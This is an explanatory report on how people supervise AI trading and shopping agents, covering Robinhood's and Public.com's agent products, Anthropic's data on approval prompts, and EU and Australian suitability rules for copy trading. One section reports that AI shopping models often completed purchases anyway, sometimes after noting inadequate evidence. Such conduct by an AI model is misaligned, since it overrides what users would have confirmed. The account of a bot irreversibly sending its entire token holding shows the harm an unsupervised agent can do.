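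If both users check half as often, the expected loss rises by about $1,320 for the user with $10,000 and by $126 for the user with $1,000. A small deposit reduces the added loss from checking less often, much as a robo-adviser's stable rules do, and it works even if the agent behaves in a way nobody predicted.

The owner of the smaller account would still expect to lose over 70% of the deposit despite checking it every week. Ring-fencing lets the owner decide in advance how much they can afford to lose, so it suits an experiment better than a retirement fund.

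The limit on trade size in the in-app agents works differently because it applies to each order separately. A $100 limit would stop an agent from spending $1,000 on one share in a single order, but the agent could still place ten $100 orders. The limit slows losses and gives the user more time to notice them, which helps only if the user eventually checks the account.

Users can weaken the ring fence by refilling the account. Someone who refills an empty $1,000 account three times has handed over $4,000, perhaps without ever deciding to risk that much. The deposit also limits losses only if the agent can't borrow or take on obligations larger than the account. At launch, Robinhood's agents could buy shares and sell the ones they held. According to Finder, they can now also trade options and cryptocurrency, but they can't place orders that combine several options. This restriction matters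 because Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment.

### A credit card for agents

The second product lets an agent shop with a virtual version of the user's Robinhood credit card, which has its own number and a spending limit that only the user can change. The agent can make purchases without approval unless the user chooses to require it for every purchase. The user can also see what the agent has bought, set a monthly limit, and delete the card with one tap.

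Robinhood's examples of what an agent could buy include a new pair of trainers if the price drops below $300 and the ingredients for a cake for no more than $50. The card has stronger default privacy protection than the trading account. The agent can't see the user's main card number or any other Robinhood account information, presumably because it doesn't need to know the user's shareholdings to make a purchase.

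A monthly limit protects an inattentive user less than a single deposit does, because the limit renews. An agent that wastes $200 a month costs the user $2,400 over a year if nobody looks at the statements. A trading agent given a single $200 deposit can't lose more than that, as long as it buys only shares and uses only the user's own money.

Many purchases are easier to check than trades. Most people can tell whether a $290 pair of trainers is the pair they wanted, and they may be able to return it if not. A user who sees that an agent has bought $290 of a company's shares may have no idea whether that was sensible, and can't count on selling them for what the agent paid. An approval prompt is therefore probably more useful for the card, but Robinhood leaves it off there by default. One reason for that may be that some purchases have to be made quickly, such as booking a sought-after restaurant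 table when one becomes free, another of the company's examples.

In July, Robinhood reported that more than a million customers had its Gold Card, which the agent's card is linked to. It did not report how many had given a card to an agent.

### How Public.com's agents differ

Public.com, a smaller US brokerage, released its own agents on 31 March 2026, two months before Robinhood. They run inside Public's app, and the user approves a plan instead of each trade. According to AINews' *Public.com Launches AI Investing Agents, Bringing Agentic Trading to Retail Investor*, the user describes a strategy in plain language. The software asks which investments and account to use and how much money to commit, then lays out a workflow. The user must review the workflow and click to create the agent before it can trade. After that, it trades whenever its conditions are met.

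One sample agent sells $3,500 of technology shares every week to build up cash for a deposit on a house. The user can read that rule once and know what to expect, so this agent resembles a robo-adviser whose client has written the rules. Other samples require more interpretation. One buys $5,000 of a company's shares when the US president posts something positive about it. People could disagree about whether a post is positive, so the software could classify one differently than the user would.

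Public's activity log records the trades an agent made and the conditions it checked that were not met. This could help a user see when an agent should have sold something and didn't, which Robinhood's notifications don't show. The user would still have to read the log, and an agent that checks prices all day would produce a very long one.

Public's agents can work in a customer's ordinary brokerage or retirement account, with the limits written into the workflow, and AINews does not describe a compulsory ring-fenced account. This access makes the agents more useful for managing a whole portfolio, but a badly written workflow might sell a customer's retirement investments, whereas a badly worded instruction at Robinhood puts only the deposit at risk.

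### Who has to watch

Robinhood's terms put the responsibility on the customer. Robinhood tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours" when an agent places an order. Customers must review the account's activity, monitor its positions and make sure the agent is working as they intended. They bear the losses if the agent makes a mistake. Robinhood says it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents.

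In the same terms, Robinhood warns that AI-driven strategies may move quickly and be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Yet it leaves all monitoring to customers, who may not be able to do it. The warning is honest, and the ring-fenced account makes the arrangement more reasonable. But the terms don't specify how often customers should check or what would count as a sign of trouble, so a customer who checks once a week may believe that is enough.

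Robinhood repeats the disclaimer for the agents in its own app, even though it chooses which models to offer and sets the defaults. Such terms may not settle who is legally responsible. In June, House Democrats pressed the SEC on how it oversees agentic trading.

Robinhood also generally earns more when agents trade more often, whether or not their owners profit. It charges no commission on shares, but trading firms and exchanges pay it for sending them customers' orders, according to The Information, a technology news outlet. Requiring approval probably prevents some trades, so Robinhood deserves credit for turning approvals on by default in its own app.

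### Who has signed up, and for what

Customers had opened more than 70,000 agentic accounts by early July, according to The Information. In its results of 29 July, Robinhood (2026) reported that nearly 100,000 customers had opened one and that the accounts held over $100 million. Roberts reports over 150,000 customers by late September, and Finder reports about 200,000 by November.

On Robinhood's earnings call of 27 October, its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said agentic accounts held over $250 million. His remarks appear in Chinese translation in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Tenev pointed out that these accounts start empty, so customers must choose to move money into them.

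*Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings* (Pawar, 2026) reports that customers had $396 billion on the platform at the end of September. Agentic accounts held $250 million, or about 0.06% of that. The 200,000 customers with agentic accounts had an average of $1,250 each in them, compared with about $13,800 for Robinhood's customers as a whole. The typical agentic account may hold much less than the average, since some people probably opened one and never put money in.

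People seem to trust Robinhood's robo-adviser with larger sums than they put in its agentic accounts. In July the robo-adviser managed nearly $2 billion for just over 300,000 customers, or roughly $6,500 each, while the average agentic account held about $1,000. The robo-adviser is older, so its customers had had more time to add money, but the difference also fits the company's description of what agentic accounts are for.

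Abhishek Fatehpuria, a Robinhood vice president, told The Information that some customers appeared to be using agents mainly for research, while others were comparing an agent's performance with their own or with that of other agents. The outlet concluded that customers were mostly using the accounts to experiment, not to replace their main accounts.

If so, early users may be watching unusually closely, because someone who has set two agents against each other wants to know which one is winning. Vanguard's clients also logged in more often just after they joined its robo-adviser, and less often later. But a person following a contest may look only at the two balances, and the agent that is ahead may have taken more risk, like the leaders in a copy-trading ranking.

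Roberts reports that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day in late September, but that figure probably includes requests for prices and other information. If these were all trades, agents would have made about 200 a day for each of 150,000 customers. Finder puts the total value of agents' trades at just over $1.6 billion, so even if a single month at that rate accounted for the whole total, the average trade would have been worth less than $2. The number of trades that a user would have to check is therefore likely to be far smaller than the 30 million figure suggests.

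### What Robinhood could publish

Robinhood's July results, its executives' opening remarks on the October call, and its product pages contain no figures on approvals, losses or disconnections. The growth in accounts shows that people are willing to try an agent, but not whether they supervise it.

The most basic missing number is how many accounts have approvals switched on. Robinhood could report it separately for outside agents and in-app agents, along with the share of in-app users who turned off the default approvals and how soon. If most users turn approvals off within a week, the default protects most of them only briefly.

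For accounts that keep approvals on, useful data would include how many proposals users approve, refuse or leave unanswered, and how long they take to respond. A thousand approvals, each made within two seconds, would suggest that users weren't reading the orders. Slower approvals would be harder to interpret, since the user might have been studying the order or doing something else. Robinhood could learn more by recording whether users opened an order's details before approving it.

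Figures on disconnections should include the account's recent results and whether the user later reconnected the agent, to help separate reactions to a falling market from responses to the agent's mistakes. Robinhood could check these figures against its support team's dispute records, which should contain some cases where an agent clearly departed from its instructions. In those cases, the time between the first wrong trade and the user's complaint would be the closest available thing to a direct measurement of the delay in the model above.

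Losses should be considered separately, because an agent can lose money while following its instructions exactly. An average return would hide the accounts with the heaviest losses. Robinhood could publish the distribution of returns, including how many accounts lost more than half of their deposits and how many of their owners then added more money. The last figure would help show how well the ring fence limits users' losses in practice.

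Robinhood may also be able to measure the effect of approvals, because it has been rolling them out to users of outside agents in stages. For a while, some customers had them and others did not. If the order was close to random, the company could compare the two groups to see whether approvals led to fewer disputes, smaller losses or earlier disconnections. It would have to count everyone who was offered approvals, including those who turned them off, because careful users are more likely to leave them on.

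## How people approve and interrupt AI agents

Programmers started using AI agents before Robinhood's customers did, and there is much better data on how programmers supervise their agents. Most of that data comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records. The first contains interactive Claude Code sessions, which the researchers could follow from start to finish. To see how behaviour changes with experience, they used all such sessions from people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The second is a random sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. For privacy reasons, the researchers used a Claude model to assess each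 action's purpose and risk.

At the time, Claude Code required approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Users can also interrupt the agent while it works. Users with about 10 sessions of experience did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds later.

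The most experienced people in these records were unusually heavy users. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. They may always have worked differently from other users.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Anthropic published these figures to explain why an automated check would replace most prompts by default, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of human review.

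A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. The French savers who acted on fewer than half of their robo-adviser's alerts were not necessarily stricter, since they could ignore an email and carry on with their day, whereas a programmer who ignores a prompt leaves the agent idle.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, a much higher rate than for single commands. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

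### Careless, or stepping in when needed?

Anthropic favors the explanation that experienced users have moved from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. They may instead have grown careless and switched off prompts they had already stopped reading. Anthropic's main evidence is the rise in interruptions, since people who had stopped watching would presumably interrupt less.

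People interrupt agents for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input from them.

Some of the rise could come from the change of setting alone, because a user who gets a prompt can refuse it instead of interrupting. Suppose that people interrupt in *m* percent of turns when they approve by hand and *a* percent when approval is automatic, whatever their experience. If turns divide between the two settings in the same proportions as sessions, then:

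0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9

The solution is *m* = 1 and *a* = 21, so the change of setting could explain the whole rise only if people interrupted about 20 times as often under automatic approval. That seems a lot, so experienced users probably interrupt more even when the setting is the same. Anthropic could check this by publishing the two rates separately.

Fewer interruptions aren't necessarily a bad sign. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because there was less to correct.

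The best way to decide between the two explanations would be to plant the same faults in the work agents do for new and experienced users. If experience makes people careless, the experienced users should miss more of the faults. If it changes only their method, they should catch at least as many, though perhaps after the agent has acted. Researchers would ideally follow the same people over time, to separate the effect of experience from differences between heavy and light users. Knowing what the agent was doing just before each interruption would also help distinguish oversight, such as stopping it from deleting the wrong folder, from interruptions made out of boredom.

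### Do people catch planted errors?

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

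That decline looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user would. Anthropic doesn't break the results down by experience with agents, so the results don't show whether experience makes people careless. The results do suggest that a user who switches off the prompts gives up less protection than it seems. If approving each step catches one dangerous command in seven, a user who watches the agent's work and steps in occasionally might do better.

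People who watch an agent work can still miss its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied a great deal. Interruption counts measure only what people do, which the study distinguishes from how well they think they are overseeing the agent and whether their oversight works.

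A clearer display may not make people much better at catching an agent's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps and summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and were more confident in their answers, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Such a display could leave someone supervising a trading agent worse off if it raised their confidence without improving their accuracy.

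### Delegating purchases and investments

Experiments with money are fewer, and several of them study agents that give advice instead of agents that make decisions for the user. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation, including paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the study varied how much people could take part at each stage. Taking part helped people repair bad plans and fix mistakes during execution, but it did not teach them when to trust the agent, and plausible-sounding plans misled them. It was also mentally tiring, and in some tasks people's changes made the plan worse. These results are a reason for caution about services such as Public.com's, whose users approve a plan once and then let the agent trade.

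In spring 2024, Choi, Kim and colleagues (*Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on how the portfolio did in a simulation. Each person then saw one of two AI recommendations, chosen at random, and could revise their choice. The recommendations came from two OpenAI models given the same information, but one put 60% of the money into products graded high or very high risk, while the other put 20% into them.

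The researchers placed every portfolio on a scale where the cautious recommendation was 0 and the aggressive one was 1. People who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up 0.37 higher on average than those who saw the cautious one, so 37% of the difference in advice reached their portfolios. For risk, expected return and the share in high-risk products, the figure was between 28% and 40%. A 40-point gap in the recommended share of high-risk products therefore became a gap of roughly 11 to 16 points, whereas an agent with discretion would have produced the full 40-point gap.

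People's judgement therefore reduced the effect of which model they got, but that judgement was not always accurate. About 27% believed their original portfolio beat the recommendation on both risk and return, when only 3% of the original portfolios did.

Half the participants also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. Among them, 41% of the difference reached their portfolios, compared with 32% among those who saw only numbers, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Choi and colleagues did not test a warning. A note that 30% of the money would go into one of the two riskiest products might have had more effect than a paragraph about balancing risk and return.

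People find it hard to tell good advice from bad. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants made better decisions with an AI adviser that tailored its advice to them, but could not tell it apart from one that didn't. They also trusted an adviser with an extroverted manner more than a conscientious one that gave better advice.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded on behalf of 69 employees without asking anyone to approve a deal. Each employee described in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and received a $100 budget. The agents then haggled with one another for a week. In the one market whose deals counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One person ended up with the same snowboard he already owned, a mistake that a confirmation prompt would very likely have caught.

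In two parallel markets, the researchers secretly gave some people a weaker model as their agent. For the same item, the stronger model got about $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. It sold one broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. But people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had made them, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was neutral. They could not see what a better agent would have got for them, and neither can a brokerage customer reading a list of an agent's completed trades.

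People are cautious when asked how much freedom they would give a shopping agent. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. In the paper's own study, 15 people acted as shoppers in 270 cases and chose between "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically". Most answers were "confirm first". People became more cautious when product information was missing, the sale was final, or the price was suspiciously low. The 16 AI models in the study often bought anyway, sometimes after reporting that the evidence was inadequate.

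Those 15 people judged hypothetical purchases and never had to answer a long run of prompts. Claude Code users did, and many turned the prompts off. A shopper who wants to confirm every purchase might do the same after a few months.

### The bot that gave away its tokens

On 22 February 2026, an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small cryptocurrency tip and instead sent its entire holding of one token. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) puts the amount at about $250,000, a figure that came from the bot. Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who built it, gives a first-hand account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash.

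Pash gave the bot a wallet with $50,000, access to trading services and an account on X, and told it to do as it liked. He describes no approval step and no limit on transfer size. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he also told it to make no mistakes. Strangers then created a token named after the bot and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The bot began routinely buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

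One morning Pash found that the bot had crashed more than six hours earlier, and he had to start a new session. He told it to read their old conversations. From these it recovered its routine of tipping beggars, but it didn't learn that it already owned about 52 million tokens. When a man asked for about $320 to treat his uncle's tetanus, the bot bought roughly $300 of tokens and only then checked its balance. It mistook all 52 million for the new purchase and sent them to him.

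Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives another explanation, that the bot was supposed to send 52,439 tokens but sent a thousand times as many. However, the bot reported sending its entire holding. Both can be true only if the intended tip was exactly a thousandth of that holding, which would be quite a coincidence. Pash's explanation is more plausible, although it rests on his word. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, and the attention raised the token's price.

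Estimates of the loss vary because the token was hard to sell in bulk. Pash valued the transfer at about $450,000 and SolanaFloor at $441,000, but the recipient reportedly got only about $40,000 when he sold the tokens within fifteen minutes.

Requiring approval could have stopped the transfer if the prompt had shown "send 52 million tokens, your entire holding, worth about $441,000", but probably not if it had shown "send tip to beggar". Pash would also have approved many ordinary tips by then, and might have tapped yes out of habit.

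Pash was attentive enough to notice the crash and restart the bot that same day, but he learned of the transfer when strangers began tagging him online. Noticing it within a minute would not have helped, because a blockchain transfer is irreversible, as OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) notes. The earlier model of delayed checking is based on small errors that repeat until the user notices, so it doesn't cover a single transfer that empties the wallet.

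The separate wallet protected Pash's other money, but the bot could lose more than the $50,000 he put in because strangers could add money to the wallet. A $500 limit on each transfer, enforced by the wallet rather than the bot's own software, would have allowed the usual tips and blocked this transfer without Pash having to watch. Finder reports that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, lets customers cap the size of their agents' trades. To prevent a loss like this, such a cap would have to cover transfers too.

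### How far habits from coding carry over

Programmers can reasonably let an agent work and step in later, because they can run the code, compare it with the old version and fix it before anyone uses it. Anthropic makes this point too, and warns that checking an agent's work in finance may take much more effort. A trade's result is a poor test of whether the trade was sensible, since even a sound portfolio loses money in many months.

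A Claude model judged only 0.8% of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample to be irreversible, but it had limited context, and nearly half of the sample was software work. The sample included agents trading cryptocurrency on their own, but Anthropic could not tell whether those trades were real. Coding agents can also do permanent damage, such as by deleting a company's live customer records.

Some financial mistakes are easier to undo than others. If an agent buys $1,000 of shares by mistake and they fall 4% before the user notices, selling them recovers $960. The shares might just as well have risen, so quickly reversing a modest trade in a widely traded share usually costs little. Reversing a mistaken sale can be more expensive, since the user may owe tax on the gain and have to buy the shares back at a higher price. According to Finder, the insurance that protects customers when a US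 brokerage fails doesn't cover any of these losses.

Approvals are therefore most valuable just before an action that the user can't easily undo. If the 0.8% figure held for one agent, a user who approved only irreversible actions would see eight prompts in 1,000 actions, few enough to read properly. A trading agent that mostly looks up prices and places one order a week could ask about every order without tiring the user. One that places 20 orders a day would reach 50 prompts by its third day, the point at which Anthropic's testers were missing about 95% of dangerous commands. However, an investor who sees those prompts over several days may not tire as quickly as a programmer who sees them in one sitting.

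## Suitability tests applied to copy trading

An approval prompt protects only a user who reads it. European law makes the firm do part of the checking by requiring it to find out whether an investment fits the client. This duty covers most copy trading, even though the person choosing the trades knows nothing about the copier.

### How a firm assesses a client

Under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, a firm that gives investment advice or manages a client's portfolio must carry out a *suitability assessment*. The firm asks about the client's knowledge and experience, their finances (including their ability to bear losses), and their aims (including how much risk they will accept). It turns the answers into a risk profile and compares that profile with the product or strategy. If the firm can't get the information it needs, it must not make a recommendation.

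Suppose a client has €10,000 and can afford to lose only €1,000 of it, because the rest is for next year's tuition. She wants to copy a leader who could plausibly lose 35% in a bad month. The most she could safely commit is:

maximum amount = loss she can bear / plausible loss = €1,000 / 0.35 ≈ €2,860

If the firm allows for two such months in a row, the plausible loss rises to about 58% and the limit falls to roughly €1,730. The firm might also reject the leader altogether, for example if he trades currencies with borrowed money and she doesn't understand how that works.

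A client's circumstances will change, so the firm may need to repeat the suitability assessment. EU rules require firms that offer periodic assessments to carry them out at least once a year. Between assessments, the firm relies on the client's old answers unless the client reports a change.

A firm that only passes on or carries out a client's orders has a lighter duty, the *appropriateness test*, which covers only whether the client has enough knowledge and experience to understand the product. A retired currency trader could pass it while betting money he needs for his care. If a client fails, the firm gives a warning, but the client can still trade. For simple products such as ordinary shares, the firm can often skip the test.

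In 2023, the European Commission proposed adding risk tolerance and the ability to bear losses to the appropriateness test, which would bring it much closer to a suitability assessment. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the wider package of retail investment reforms in December 2025. Member states have to write such changes into national law before firms must follow them, so the existing tests still apply.

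### When copying counts as portfolio management

The applicable test depends on what the client must do before each trade. ESMA examines several arrangements in its 2023 briefing on copy trading.

| What the client does | Likely service | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks once, after which the firm copies every trade | Portfolio management | Suitability |
| Has a limited time to cancel each trade before it goes ahead | Portfolio management | Suitability |
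| Must approve each trade, after a personal recommendation | Investment advice | Suitability |
| Must approve each trade, without a personal recommendation | Passing on or carrying out orders | Appropriateness |

A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on the client's circumstances, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023).

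ESMA treats an arrangement as discretion even if the client has ten minutes to cancel each trade, because the trade still goes ahead if the client is asleep. Setting a stop-loss or a borrowing limit, or approving a batch of future trades in advance, doesn't usually change the classification. This seems right given how often people do nothing. The French savers acted on fewer than half of their robo-adviser's alerts, and if trades had gone ahead unless cancelled, all the ones they ignored would have gone through.

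The rule in the last row of the table is harder to defend. A platform that makes clients tap to approve each copied trade, and doesn't personally recommend the trade to them, may owe them only the lighter test. The law then relies on the client's approval, though clients may tap without reading, as most of Anthropic's testers seem to have done when a prompt showed them a dangerous command. ESMA limits this problem somewhat, because it considers it highly unlikely that a single firm with a direct link to the leaders is only carrying out orders.

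Cryptocurrency platforms in the EU have had their own law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), since December 2024. But Skadden's *Update on MiCA Implementation* (2025) advises platforms that offer copy trading to consult ESMA's older guidance when working out which service they provide.

TradeInformer's *ESMA is mad about copy trading* reports that most brokers lack a licence for portfolio management and pay another company to provide that part of the service. A copier may then deal with three parties: the leader who chooses the trades, the company that turns them into orders, and the broker that carries them out. ESMA makes the firm that provides portfolio management responsible for suitability, but a copier who sees only the broker's app may not know which firm that is.

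### The notice after a 10% loss

Classifying automatic copying as portfolio management also entitles copiers to notice of large losses. Under the EU regulation that accompanies MiFID II, a portfolio manager must tell the client when the portfolio has fallen by 10% since the start of the reporting period, and again at each further 10%. The manager must send the notice by the end of the business day on which the portfolio crosses the threshold. Reporting periods usually last three months, or one month if the portfolio uses borrowed money.

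A copier with €10,000 on 1 January should therefore get a notice if the portfolio falls to €9,000 and another if it falls to €8,000. In April, losses start being measured from the portfolio's value at that time. A portfolio that lost 9% every quarter would be down to about €6,860 after a year without triggering a notice, although the client would receive a regular statement each quarter.

The notice is most informative when large losses are unusual. If returns are random and average zero, a portfolio with 8% yearly volatility, about the level of the Vanguard robo-adviser's, has less than a 1% chance of triggering a notice in any quarter. At 60% volatility, which a leader who borrows heavily could easily reach, the chance is about 70%. The robo-adviser's client would therefore have good reason to look into a notice, while the copier would get one in most quarters and might soon stop opening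 them, despite having money at much greater risk.

Like a stop-loss, the notice also misses a leader who takes far more risk, as long as the bets pay off.

Direct evidence that these notices change what clients do is hard to find. The closest comparison is the French robo-adviser's emails, which led people to act, though only half as often in falling markets. Those emails led to a specific proposal that the user could accept, whereas a loss notice need not suggest anything. Some copiers may also avoid looking at their account just after the firm has warned them, as UK investors with losing stocks were less willing to take a paid survey about those stocks.

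Others may overreact, like the people in the UK robo-advice experiment who moved away from a sound portfolio after one bad week, so more notices are not necessarily better. A notice would be more useful if it also showed whether the leader had recently changed what they trade or how much they bet, which would help the copier distinguish bad luck from a change of strategy.

### eToro's screening test in Australia

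In August 2023, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's markets regulator, filed a case accusing eToro of running a test that had sensible questions but let almost everyone through.

The eToro case concerns *contracts for difference* (CFDs) rather than copy trading. CFDs let people bet on the price of an asset without owning it, often with borrowed money. The case also concerns an Australian legal duty about groups of customers, not suitability assessments of individual clients. A firm must define the group that a product is meant for, called its *target market*, and sell the product in a way that is likely to reach that group. eToro used a questionnaire to decide who belonged, so the case is still useful evidence of how screening can fail.

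According to ASIC's *Concise Statement* (2023), a client at first needed only 5 of 41 points to pass eToro's test. From late January 2022, eToro excluded people only if they failed a trading test or a risk test, both of which were difficult to fail.

A client failed the trading test only if they had never traded shares or cryptocurrency, had no experience of investing with borrowed money, had no financial knowledge, and could not pick out a correct statement about CFDs. Someone with no experience or knowledge could pass by recognising that $100 with 20 times leverage amounts to a $2,000 investment. That person might still not realise that a 5% fall in the price would wipe out the $100.

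A client failed the risk test only if they were saving for a home or for the future, chose the lowest of five risk levels, earned less than A$200,000 a year and had less than A$200,000 in cash and similar assets. A cautious person saving for a home therefore passed if they had A$200,000 in the bank, even though that money may well have been their deposit for the home.

Both tests failed only people who gave every bad answer, a rule that excludes very few. If half of applicants gave each of the five bad answers in the trading test, and the answers were unrelated, only about 3% would fail (0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). Failing people for any one bad answer would be just as crude, because it would exclude about 97%. A reasonable test would look for particular combinations, such as a low tolerance for risk in someone saving for a home.

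ASIC alleges that eToro's screening test excluded 8% of clients in the first period and 6% afterwards. Clients could retake the test as often as they liked, and ASIC also alleges that eToro prompted them when they chose answers that could make them fail. Once a client changes an answer to pass, the firm can't know which answer was true.

Between October 2021 and mid-June 2023, 29,965 clients opened accounts that they used to trade CFDs. ASIC lists many of them in overlapping groups, based on what they had told eToro about themselves.

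| What the client reported | Clients | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cash and similar assets below A$10,000 | 11,376 | 38% |
| Had never traded with borrowed money | 11,241 | 38% |
| No financial knowledge | 9,864 | 33% |
| Yearly income below A$10,000 | 5,623 | 19% |
| Trading mainly to save for a home | 3,179 | 11% |
| Low tolerance for risk | 1,388 | 5% |

If these figures are right, eToro had collected the facts it needed to identify many people for whom CFDs were a poor choice, but its scoring missed them. A further 6,217 clients failed an assessment of their trading knowledge, which eToro did not use to exclude anyone.

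About 65% of the clients lost money on the trades they closed, A$26.2 million in all, or roughly A$1,340 each. This doesn't show that the screening caused the losses, since 68% of retail CFD investors across the Australian industry lost money in the 2024 financial year, according to ASIC. Better screening at eToro might therefore have meant fewer people lost money they couldn't spare, without making the remaining clients any more successful.

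ASIC also points out that eToro earned more if more people passed, and that clients who passed might reasonably have believed someone had properly assessed whether CFDs suited them. That belief matters for oversight because passing a weak test gives clients a reason not to question the product's suitability, which they might have questioned if there had been no test.

eToro has said little in public about the substance of the claims. A spokesperson said in August 2023 that the company would respond after considering them and had since revised its target market, as Kitco's *Australia's financial regulator sues eToro for exposing unqualified clients to volatile crypto* (2023) reports. In its annual report of March 2026, eToro described the case as ongoing and warned investors of possible penalties and a class action. The trial had been due to start in October 2025, and ASIC listed further hearing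 days for 27 and 28 April 2026. Its timeline still showed no judgment in July, so these remain allegations.

ASIC began pressing the rest of the industry before the court had ruled. Between October 2024 and December 2025 it reviewed 52 firms that issue CFDs. By its count, 44 improved their questionnaires and 42 introduced or significantly improved their monitoring of clients' trading results. Monitoring may prove the more valuable change, since it can help a firm notice when people who passed the test are losing money they can't afford to lose. But these totals cover changes in firms' procedures and don't measure how many unsuitable clients the new procedures have turned away.

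### Do the answers predict what people do?

People's stated aims can have little to do with their trading. In the eToro figures, more than 3,000 people who gave saving for a home as their main purpose traded CFDs, which few financial advisers would suggest for that goal. They may have answered the questionnaire carelessly, or they may have answered truthfully and hoped to save a deposit faster.

Even a careful measure of risk tolerance can predict behaviour poorly. The Heidelberg experiment measured risk tolerance using lotteries with real money, which should be more informative than a ticked box marked "medium risk". Yet about a third of the people who saw nobody else's results chose the riskiest asset, although their lottery choices implied that almost none of them should want it.

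This is not a decisive objection to suitability tests, which are meant to establish what would be good for the client, not to forecast what the client will do. If people's answers matched their later choices perfectly, there would be little need for a firm to step in. The more serious problem is that a firm can't easily tell whether to believe a client's answers or their later choices. The lottery choice may have captured what the Heidelberg students really wanted, in which case a firm should have kept most of them away from the risky asset. Or they may have felt differently about risk when the choice looked like an investment.

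ASIC's filing gives the number of clients who reported no financial knowledge and the number who lost money, but not how many belonged to both groups. Firms could use records they already have to check whether clients who failed a knowledge test went on to lose a larger share of their savings than clients who passed. If so, the test would be measuring something useful. Firms could also compare clients who passed at the first attempt with those who passed only after changing their answers. A large difference in losses would be a strong argument against unlimited retries.

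### When the leader changes strategy

Even a good questionnaire describes only the copier. The firm also has to describe the leader's strategy, which the leader can change the next day.

ESMA acknowledges that leaders choose trades without knowing the results of their copiers' suitability assessments. It expects the firm to make up for this by selecting leaders, evaluating how they trade and limiting what they can do. It suggests that supervisors ask, among other things, whether the firm's systems can stop an unsuitable trade from being copied automatically, for instance after a leader switches to a different kind of investment. A firm that did all this would check the leader throughout, and its checks would work even if the copier never logged in.

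Some changes are much easier for a firm to catch than others. Software can easily block a leader's first trade in leveraged currencies if the copier agreed only to shares. It can also enforce any cap in the copier's agreement on how much goes into one company. But a leader who stops closing losing trades makes the strategy riskier without buying anything new. The firm would have to notice a change in the leader's habits, and a leader with a record of only a few months may not have settled habits to compare with.

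Blocking trades can also increase a copier's risk. Suppose a leader holds €1,000 of a company's shares and buys an option that limits the loss on them to €100. A copier with the same amount at stake isn't allowed to trade options, so the firm copies only the shares. If the shares fall by 30%, the leader loses €100 plus the price of the option, and the copier loses €300. Each decision to block a trade may look sensible but leave the copier with a portfolio that nobody chose. It would be safer for the firm to stop copying that leader altogether, or not to offer the leader to that client.

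Advertising rules could help copiers choose better at the start. If a firm shows past performance, ESMA expects the figures to cover the previous five years, or complete 12-month periods if the service is newer, and not to be the most prominent part of the advertisement. TraderWagon's ranking by 30-day returns would fit badly with that standard. ESMA also tells supervisors to check whether leaders' pay depends on how many people copy them, as it does at eToro, because this can reward leaders for attracting attention instead of serving their existing copiers.

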